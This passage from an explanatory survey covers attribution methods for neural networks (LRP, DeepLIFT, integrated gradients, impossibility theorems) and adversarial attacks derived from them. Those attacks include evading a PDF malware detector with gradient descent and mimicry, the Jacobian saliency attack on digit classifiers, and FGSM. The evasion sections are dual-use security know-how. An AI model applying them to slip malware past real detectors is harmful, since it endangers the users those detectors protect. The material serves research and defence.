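This rarely works for a whole network. A good root point would be the same image with the object removed and everything else intact, but a search for the nearest root can end at an image that looks identical to the original, so the difference x − x̃ contains almost nothing to explain. Samek and colleagues add that the gradients of deep networks vary so erratically that a single expansion gives a noisy result.

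Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced by Montavon and colleagues, replaces the intractable Taylor expansion of the whole network with a small expansion for each neuron. A ReLU neuron is simple enough that a root point can be found with algebra, and different root points lead to different rules for dividing the neuron's score among its inputs.

The basic rule comes from shrinking all of a neuron's inputs towards zero. Each input then moves by xᵢ, so its term in the expansion is proportional to xᵢwᵢⱼ.

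The positive-weights rule (or z⁺ rule) comes from a root point closer to the data. It applies to a neuron with output max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), where no input xᵢ is negative and the bias bⱼ is zero or less. Suppose the neuron's relevance Rⱼ equals its output and is positive.

1. Shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction t, and leave the other inputs alone.
2. At t = 1 only zero or negative terms remain, so the neuron is off. At some t between 0 and 1 the sum must reach exactly zero, and this is the root point.
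3. Up to that point the sum has fallen by t Σₖ xₖw⁺ₖⱼ, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fall equals Rⱼ, so t = Rⱼ / Σₖ xₖw⁺ₖⱼ.
4. The term for input i is its weight times the distance it moved, t xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ.

Substituting t and adding up over all the neurons j that input i feeds gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖw⁺ₖⱼ) Rⱼ

This is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It conserves relevance exactly and never produces a negative value. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that using a map without negative values means assuming that no pixel contradicts the decision.

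They prove these properties for networks with one layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance depends on its own output and on everything above it. Samek and colleagues handle this by approximating relevance as the neuron's output times a constant. They argue, without proving it, that the constant changes little when the inputs change, because it averages over many neurons.

### A network where the rules disagree

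A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how much depends on the rule:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), f = h₁ + 2h₂

At x = (1, 1) both hidden neurons output 1, so f = 3. The output neuron gives relevance 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, and they pass it on as follows:

| Relevance to divide | Basic rule: x₁, x₂ | Positive-weights rule: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from h₁ | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
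| 2 from h₂ | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Total | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both sets of scores sum to 3, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. The gradient at this point is (2, 1), so gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also give these scores, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

The two rules differ in how they treat x₂, which adds 2 to the score through h₂ and subtracts 1 through h₁. The basic rule gives x₂ its net contribution of 1. The positive-weights rule ignores x₂'s negative contribution, which leaves x₁ with only 1 of the 2 units it sent to h₁.

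Changing the inputs doesn't fully settle which ranking is right. A small decrease in x₁ lowers the score twice as fast as the same decrease in x₂, which favours the basic rule. But setting either input to zero while the other stays at 1 lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the inputs would tie in a deletion test. If both start at zero, whichever input is set to 1 first adds 2 and the other adds 1. The two rules' attributions happen to match those from the two orders, and the Shapley value, which averages over the orders, is 1.5 for each input.

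A later rule, LRP-γ, multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing relevance, so γ = 0 gives the basic rule and a very large γ approaches the positive-weights rule. In this network the inputs tie at γ = 0.5, and above that x₂ ranks first. A user who chooses γ to get a cleaner-looking heatmap may therefore also change which input ranks as more important.

### DeepLIFT and equivalent networks

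DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each neuron's activity for the input with its activity for a baseline. In the backward pass, it replaces each ReLU's derivative with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the flat function, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, while its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is one half, so x gets an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same attribution, but DeepLIFT doesn't need to follow a path.

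The price is implementation invariance. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so it doesn't matter how a network splits a calculation into steps. Ratios of finite changes don't obey it in general. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that always give the same output:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of the first network but 2 and −1 to those of the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP has the same problem as DeepLIFT if it redistributes the biases' share among the inputs. If it leaves that share with the biases, its basic rule equals gradient times input and is invariant, but the inputs' attributions no longer add up to the score.

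This is a fault if the aim is to explain only the classifier's behaviour, because two networks that compute the same function should then get the same attribution. It might be acceptable if the aim is to explain how a particular network reaches its output.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raised a more damaging objection to the positive-weights rule. It proved that the more layers relevance passes down through, the less the resulting map depends on where the relevance started.

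The cause is the repeated multiplication of matrices without negative entries. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and in every layer the first upper neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, while the second upper neuron sends 40% and 60%. After five layers, the first neuron holds 57.2% of the relevance if all of it started at the first neuron, and 57.0% if all of it started at the second. The total is conserved, but its final distribution barely depends on where it started. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank 1, so the upper layers can change only the overall scale of the map.

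The upper layers distinguish the classes. Sixt and colleagues computed two maps for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, one for the correct class and one for a random class, using two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the methods that lose information in this way, the two maps were almost identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the positive-weights rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

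The basic rule avoids the problem because it is equivalent to a gradient method, and DeepLIFT avoids it because it mixes positive and negative relevance. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 includes some negative relevance, but not enough to prevent the problem.

Users of LRP had noticed the weakness and begun to apply different rules to different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual combination. It applies the basic or ε rule to the fully connected layers near the output, where class information matters most. It applies the αβ rule to the convolutional layers, where the basic rule gives noisy maps, and a special rule to the pixels.

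Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the combination by measuring the share of positive relevance inside a box around the object, using 50,000 images from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. They first checked that hiding the object lowered the score more than hiding the background, which meant that a faithful map should highlight the object. The combined rules located objects better than a single rule for all layers, and they separated a cat from a dog in the same picture.

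Sixt and colleagues tested this combination too and found that it only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the upper layers changed the maps, but mostly in how bright each region was. The fine detail within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the convolutional layers still removed most of the information about the class.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use boxes to measure whether a map finds the right region, and the combined rules can do that. The boxes don't test whether the stripes or edges that a map highlights inside the region led to this class rather than another, and Sixt and colleagues give good reason to doubt that they did. Samek and colleagues defend the preference for positive contributions in convolutional layers by arguing that the effect of a single pixel is hard to identify there,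 so it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels. That defence supports using the maps to see which region mattered, but not to identify which details within it did.

### What a complete attribution cannot predict

Integrated gradients keep the information from later layers, but in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) question whether an attribution can predict the effect of changing a feature. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

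Three functions of a single input show the difficulty. All of them output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first is the flat function, the second is x/2, and the third rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the input's attribution at x = 2 to be 1 for all three functions, yet a small increase in x from there leaves the first unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

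Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that the method treats each feature separately when the function is a sum of one-feature functions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model that has both, because the model's output can change between the input and the baseline by whatever amount produces that attribution.

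A user who tries to tell two local behaviours apart from the attribution alone therefore has no guarantee of beating a coin toss. Formally, let sensitivity here be the lowest rate, over all models, at which the user detects a behaviour that is present, and let specificity be the lowest rate at which the user correctly reports that it is absent. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

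and random guessing already achieves equality. The proof needs a class of models rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are, and a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do reveal the behaviour. Nor does it apply directly to LRP, whose result can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

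This is a worst case over all possible models, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the change in output when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. On tables, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, which makes sense because the test concerns the model's behavior near the input. On images, every method was near chance. The image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps, however, because the test moved one pixel at a time and people usually read a heatmap by region.

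Integrated gradients is meant to divide the difference between two outputs, not to make such predictions, and 1 is the correct attribution for all three functions above. But people do read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, although such values can also result from effects that cancel out.

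They advise defining the question and then running the model many times. For ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features considered together, so the approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search.

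### Relevance in transformers

Much of the recent work adapts these methods to transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. This is difficult because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, whereas the rules above assume fixed weights. For example, the score f = x·y is 6 at (2, 3), but gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor. The attributions sum to 12, which violates conservation. Assigning half of the product to each factor would restore it.

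Relevance scores can be used without a person looking at a heatmap. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes the relevance of each token (a piece of text or image) while a model is answering, with the aim of reducing made-up statements. It uses AttnLRP, a set of rules that Achtibat and colleagues designed for transformers in 2024. *CRANE* (2026) stops the backward pass at neurons inside the model and adds up each neuron's relevance over all the tokens to find the neurons that a particular language depends on.

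Other work changes the decomposition itself. A transformer's output depends on each token's position as well as its identity, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier rules left position out. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients layer by layer to trace how information flows within each layer.

Writing new rules for every architecture takes a lot of work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by attaching rules to elementary operations instead of layers. Automatic differentiation software already records these operations as a graph during the forward pass. The algorithm goes backward through the graph from the output, and normally passes relevance on from an operation only after that operation has received all of its own. When an operation's relevance can't yet be divided, the algorithm records the pending steps as a "promise" and completes them later.

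## Explanation methods turned into attacks on a malware detector and a digit classifier

Anyone who knows which features led to a classifier's decision also knows which ones to change to reverse it. Researchers built two early attacks from explanation methods. The first adapted a tool for comparing the shapes of brain structures to get malicious files past a malware detector. The second adapted the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues to make a network misread handwritten digits. Later researchers also used attacks as explanations.

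### The discriminative direction

Golland, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), developed the shape tool for a study of schizophrenia. A support vector machine had learned to distinguish patients from healthy people by the outline of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. It returned only a label, so medical researchers could not see how the two groups' shapes differed. To show the difference, Golland used the discriminative direction, the small change that moves an input towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible.

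A kernel classifier such as this one maps each input x to a point in a space with many more dimensions, and separates the classes there with a flat boundary. Let w be the vector perpendicular to that boundary. The output f(x) depends only on how far the point lies along w. Ideally one would move the point exactly along w, but usually no real input corresponds to the result. Golland therefore considers all small changes dx of a given length and looks for the one whose effect in the larger space, dz, strays least from w:

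minimise ‖dz‖² − (dz·w)² / ‖w‖²

Here ‖dz‖² is the squared length of the whole movement and (dz·w)²/‖w‖² is the squared length of the part along w, so the difference measures irrelevant change. To first order, dz·w equals ∇f·dx.

With the Gaussian kernel, dz has the same length for every dx of a given length. Minimising the irrelevant part then means maximising ∇f·dx, so the discriminative direction is the gradient. The same holds for a linear classifier. With a polynomial kernel of degree two or more, the length of dz can depend on the direction of dx, so the steepest direction may bring in irrelevant changes, and the discriminative direction can differ from the gradient.

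Golland coloured the surface of each hippocampus to show where it would move in or out along the discriminative direction. The main difference was in the bulbous head. The changes that would make a patient's hippocampus look healthier were nearly the reverse of those that would make a healthy one look like a patient's.

Following this direction can also produce shapes that no brain has. In *Regularized Discriminative Direction for Shape Difference Analysis*, Zhou, Hartley and colleagues tested Golland's method on images where the right change is easy to see. When they used it to turn a 5 into an 8, it added the missing strokes but also a lot of noise. When they used it to turn a right-hand view of a face towards a left-hand view, the result did not reliably remain a face. Their remedy keeps the altered input close to the distribution of nearby training examples. The digits then changed mostly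 where they needed to, and the faces remained those of the same people.

They also compared the hippocampi of 219 women and 181 men. The corrected method found differences in fewer places than Golland's, and its results agreed better with an independent study that described shape differently. Nobody knows the true differences, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the results on digits and faces.

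The fault that Zhou and colleagues corrected can help an attacker. An image that crosses the decision boundary without coming to resemble the other class makes a good attack, even though it is a poor explanation.

### Evading a PDF malware detector

Attacks on classifiers predate the interest in deep networks. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the field to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing the text of emails. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers with a gradient method, and names Golland's technique as the method's inspiration. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) later traced the connections between this security research and the work on deep networks.

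The detector in their experiment gives each file x a number g(x), which is positive for files it considers malicious and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the file has changed. The attacker pushes g as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could catch a barely disguised file by adjusting the threshold. The search takes repeated small steps against the gradient of g, and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

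The limit d_max represents the attacker's effort and has little to do with what a person would notice, since nobody inspects the internal structure of a PDF before opening it. As Serban and colleagues point out, early attacks on spam filters could change every character of a message. The later literature on adversarial examples introduced the requirement that changes be very small.

The detector counts how often certain keywords occur in a PDF. Each keyword marks a type of object in the file, and the training files contained about 100 different keywords. Removing an object without corrupting the file is difficult, but the PDF format makes it easy to append a new version with extra objects. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker raise keyword counts but never lower them, a constraint they write as x⁰ ≤ x. The distance d is then the number of keywords added. Because counts are whole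 numbers, each step adds the keyword that best matches the direction of descent.

They collected 500 malicious files from a malware archive and 500 legitimate files from the web. They split these at random into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, and measured success by the share of malicious files it missed as d_max rose from 0 to 50.

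The attacker has either perfect or limited knowledge of the detector. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained detector and can compute its gradient. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the keywords and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data, so the attacker trains a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and follows its gradient instead. Biggio and colleagues trained each surrogate on 100 files, a fifth of the number used for the target, and labelled the files by querying the target.

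Linear support vector machines almost always missed a malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. As in the ℓ1 attack on the four-input example, the attack adds the same keyword repeatedly, usually /Linearized. Evading support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel took somewhat more additions. Attacks through a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge.

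The surrogate result may overstate what a real attacker could do. The 100 files came from the same two collections as the target's training data, and a real attacker would have to find equally representative files. The attack is realistic in another respect, because keyword counts are easy to turn back into files. An attacker can raise the /Comment count by inserting comments, or the /PageLayout count by adding pages. Other detectors use features that are much harder to convert back into a working file.

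### Mimicry where the gradient is flat

Neural networks looked much safer than support vector machines. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without getting past the detector. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero.

The output of their network is g = σ(h), where h is the score before the sigmoid, so every entry of the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor falls from 0.25 at h = 0 to about 0.00005 at h = 10. The gradient was therefore less useful to the attacker when the network was more confident that a file was malicious, an early case of gradient masking. Differentiating h instead of g would remove this factor, though the sigmoids in the hidden layer can also shrink the gradient.

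Biggio and colleagues got past the flat regions by adding a mimicry term, which rewards the attacker for resembling legitimate files:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to the same limits

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ, and k is a bump centred on each file, similar to the bumps Baehrens and colleagues used to build their stand-in classifier. Here h is the width of the bumps, not the network's score. The total is high where legitimate files are common, and λ sets its weight.

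In the experiment, λ was 500, h was 10 and the sum covered at most the 50 nearest legitimate files. Suppose one of 50 such files differs from the current file by 20 keywords. Adding one of the missing keywords lowers that file's term in the objective by about 0.14, even if g doesn't change. The attacker therefore has a direction to follow even where the gradient of g doesn't provide one.

Mimicry made attacks on neural networks much more successful, whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge. It also helped against some support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. It reduced the success rate against linear support vector machines, because the gradient already gave the most direct route and imitating legitimate files requires adding more keywords. The rule against removing keywords also limits how closely a malicious file can resemble a legitimate one.

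How safe the networks appeared thus depended on the attack method. Someone who tested them only with plain gradient descent would have rated them safer than the support vector machines and perhaps chosen them for that reason.

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the effect of mimicry on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to distinguish a 3 from a 7, then attacked an image of a 3. The attack could change the image by no more than the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, though it looked little like one. With mimicry, the classifier's score fell more slowly, but the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

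This is close to Zhou and colleagues' correction to Golland's method, since both keep the altered input near real data. Zhou and colleagues wanted to show the difference between two classes accurately, while the attackers wanted to avoid regions with no training data, where a classifier's behaviour is hard to predict from a surrogate.

### Adversarial saliency maps

A plain saliency map doesn't give an attacker enough information, because it omits the signs of the derivatives and covers only one class at a time. To make a network classify a 0 as a 7, an attacker has to raise the score for 7 relative to the scores for all the other digits.

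Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed a map for this purpose. They begin with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂F_j/∂x_i of every output j with respect to every input i. For an image of 784 pixels and ten digits, it has 7,840 entries. The adversarial saliency map combines these into one number per pixel for a chosen target class t:

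S(x, t)ᵢ = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|

This applies only if raising the pixel's value neither lowers the target's output nor raises the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, the pixel gets a score of zero. A second version of the map, with the signs reversed, finds pixels whose values should be lowered.

Papernot and colleagues compute the derivatives before the softmax because the softmax produces extreme values. Using the softmax outputs would also make one of the conditions redundant. Probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest.

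Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack chooses pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which neither pixel qualifies alone but the pair does:

| Pixels raised | Derivative of the target | Summed derivative of the others | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ alone | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| p₂ alone | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The attack then proceeds greedily:

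1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest value in the map.
3. Set both to their maximum and exclude them from further changes.
4. Stop if the network now predicts the target or the limit on changed pixels has been reached. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack limits how many pixels it changes, a measure known as ℓ0, but it can change each one as much as the pixel's range allows. It never undoes a choice, so it may miss a smaller set of pixels that would also work. Checking pairs of pixels is manageable for small images, since 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of input values, so the search would need a shortcut.

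The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network. Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Lowering pixel values succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. They suggest that removing pixels leaves the network less information that could lead it to misclassify the image.

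The attack had the most trouble imitating a 1 or a 7 and little trouble with a 0, 8 or 9, perhaps because it could add ink but not remove it. The share of zero entries in the first adversarial saliency map predicted this difficulty fairly well, so a developer could use the map to estimate which images are most vulnerable before anyone attacks them.

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants online to check whether people still saw the original digit. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of altered digits with at most 112 changed pixels. With more changed pixels, accuracy fell to 71%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but the results show only that people could usually still recognize the digit. They didn't ask participants whether the images looked tampered with, and pixels at full brightness on a dark background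 are easy to notice.

When the attack was run on a completely blank image, the pixels it switched on formed a recognisable digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. The attack can therefore also show some of what the network associates with a class.

### Adversarial perturbations as explanations

A common kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, observe that an adversarial perturbation fits this definition exactly. But it explains an image's classification poorly, because it tends to spread over the background as well as the object, and people can't see it.

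They suspected that part of the problem lay in the depth of the network. A small change to the input can grow at every layer, so an attack can flip the decision without touching anything meaningful. To prevent this, they penalise changes inside the network as well as changes to the image:

minimise (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the margin, the score of the original class minus that of its strongest rival. T is a negative target such as −2, so the term (M(x′) − T)² pushes the image across the decision boundary. C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l, and the penalty on layer outputs, called a perceptual loss, keeps the outputs for the altered image close to those for the original. The saliency map is the size of the resulting change at each pixel, with or without blurring.

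Without the perceptual loss, the method comes close to a plain gradient map. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and if the original and altered images lie on the same linear piece, the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the decision points along the gradient of the margin. The perceptual loss made the maps concentrate on objects. Elliott and colleagues drew boxes around the salient region in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With each method's best threshold, the box missed the object in 43% of images with the perceptual loss, 46% without it and 44% for integrated gradients. Multiplying the map by the gradient reduced the 43% to 41%.

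Deletion and insertion tests gave a mixed result:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Perceptual loss, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Perceptual loss, strong blur | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The unblurred map had the best deletion score of all the methods Elliott and colleagues compared, but a mediocre insertion score. With enough blur to fix the insertion score, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both tests. They chose which layers to penalise by trying many combinations on sample images, while the other methods ran with the settings their software provided. Small advantages over those methods may therefore come from tuning.

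The maps depended on what the network had learned. As Elliott and colleagues randomised more of its layers, the highlighted area spread away from the object and then mostly disappeared. The failures they list include maps that highlighted children near a tricycle or people in front of a mountain. These maps might be correct explanations if the classifier uses people as evidence for tricycles and mountains.

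The altered image looks the same as the original, so a user needs a heatmap to see the changes, whereas the changes in the digits redrawn by Baehrens and colleagues were visible without one.

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign a chosen label to many different photographs, drawn from a set of 256. They used many images because, they argue, a perturbation computed for one image reflects that image's peculiarities. They accumulated gradient steps over batches of the photographs and periodically strengthened the parts of the perturbation that most activated the network's deeper layers. Shapes that people could associate with the target label, such as nails, gradually emerged in the perturbation.

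Researchers disagree about why networks are vulnerable. Some argued that ordinary classifiers rely on features people cannot perceive, and that only special training brings their features closer to human vision. Jalwana and colleagues obtained recognisable shapes from VGG-16, a standard network without such training, and say this drastically weakens the argument. Their result does show that the network responds to some features people would recognise. But a network can use both features people can perceive and features they cannot, and averaging over many photographs may favour the perceptible ones. The evidence that the shapes are recognisable is also a selection of pictures, and the pattern describes a class in general instead of explaining why one photograph received its label.

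Attacks can also supply the baseline that integrated gradients need. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, object that the usual black image is an arbitrary choice. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input for which the decision has changed, so whatever separates it from the original must matter to the classifier. Their method AttEXplore++, like the earlier AttEXplore, follows an attack step by step and adds up, for each pixel,

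Aᵢ = Σ_t Δxᵢᵗ × gᵢᵗ

where Δxᵢᵗ is the change to pixel i at step t and gᵢᵗ is the gradient of the loss there. The path bends because the attack recomputes its direction at every step. If the steps are small and g is the true gradient, the attributions add up to the total change in the loss, which is the completeness property again. Several attacks replace the gradient with a smoothed or averaged version, and then the sum no longer has to match.

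Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline without any signal, but an adversarial example keeps nearly the whole original image. A map computed against a black image shows what distinguishes the photograph from an empty input, while a map computed against an adversarial example shows which changes moved the image across the decision boundary in that particular attack. A different attack may change the image in another way and produce a different map.

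Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. These are the scores for Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T, a transformer:

| Method | Inception-v3: insertion, deletion | MaxViT-T: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.227, 0.027 | 0.530, 0.172 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293, 0.021 | 0.643, 0.112 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461, 0.029 | 0.588, 0.129 |
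| AttEXplore++ | 0.534, 0.050 | 0.637, 0.175 |

AttEXplore++ had better insertion scores than AttEXplore on all five networks, but worse deletion scores. Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight because removing pixels can trigger adversarial behaviour in the network and distort the deletion score. That concern is reasonable, but the weighting also favours their method. On MaxViT-T, SmoothGrad beat AttEXplore++ on both measures without using an attack. The researchers also picked whichever attack worked best for each network, which gives AttEXplore++ an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

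### Attribution inside later attacks

Attackers who cannot inspect a deep network still use surrogates, as in the PDF experiment. An adversarial example made on a surrogate may exploit a quirk of that model and fail on the target, so a lot of research is about making examples transfer between networks. Some of the resulting attacks use ideas from attribution methods.

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG), for instance, replaces the gradient at each step of the attack with integrated gradients. It also keeps part of the previous direction:

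gᵗ⁺¹ = μgᵗ + IG(xᵗ) / ‖IG(xᵗ)‖₁

The number μ sets how much of the previous direction remains. Integrated gradients average the slope over a long path, so the direction depends less on the surrogate's slope at a single point. The neuron attribution-based attack computes how much each internal neuron contributes to the output, then disrupts the most important ones. Its premise is that different networks rely on similar features, even if their input gradients differ.

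AttEXplore++ uses MIG, an attack built from an attribution method, to produce attributions for Inception-v3. Its insertion score was 0.534 with MIG, compared with 0.406 with a basic iterative attack that follows the sign of the plain gradient.

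## The fast gradient sign method and why small perturbations work

An attacker who alters a photograph has less freedom than Biggio and colleagues had with PDF files, because a person may look at the result. Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a deep network mislabel an image (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). They found changes too small to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

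### The search for the smallest perturbation

Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f that returns a label, and a wrong label l. The search looks for the shortest perturbation r that produces this label:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The condition on the label has no slope to follow, because a label either changes or doesn't. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong label:

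minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The number c sets how heavily the method penalises distortion. If c is too high, the image changes too little to get a new label, and if it is too low, the image changes more than it needs to. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method tries different values of c to find the adversarial example closest to the original. For each value, the L-BFGS optimisation algorithm uses the input gradient to adjust the image over many steps. The result only approximates the smallest perturbation because a network's loss has many local minima.

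The search succeeded on every image tested. For 64 photographs classified by AlexNet, a convolutional network, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

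Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to about 790,000, so the network's structure gives little protection against small changes, though there may be no input that reaches this limit.

### Perturbations that transfer between networks

If a perturbation exploited an accident of one training run, it shouldn't affect another network. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. Then they made adversarial examples for A from the test digits and showed them to B and C:

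| Test digits | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Distorted for A, as found (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Distorted for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation that fools A only just crosses A's decision boundary, which may explain why it often fails on the other networks. Enlarging it by more than half makes it transfer much better. C was trained on none of A's training images, so overfitting to particular images can't fully explain the transfer, though sharing training data clearly helped. Transfer was also uneven, with enlarged examples made for C fooling A only 27% of the time.

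Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets that are rarely hit by chance but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. That would explain why random noise fails to produce adversarial examples, but not why two networks would have pockets in the same places.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the long search with a single step. They approximate the loss J near the image x by a straight line and, as in the four-input example, move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

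x̃ = x + ε sign(∇J(x))

The method needs one backward pass. It always uses the largest perturbation allowed rather than searching for the smallest one that changes the prediction. Against a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, a perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks did little better:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error | Average confidence |
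|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

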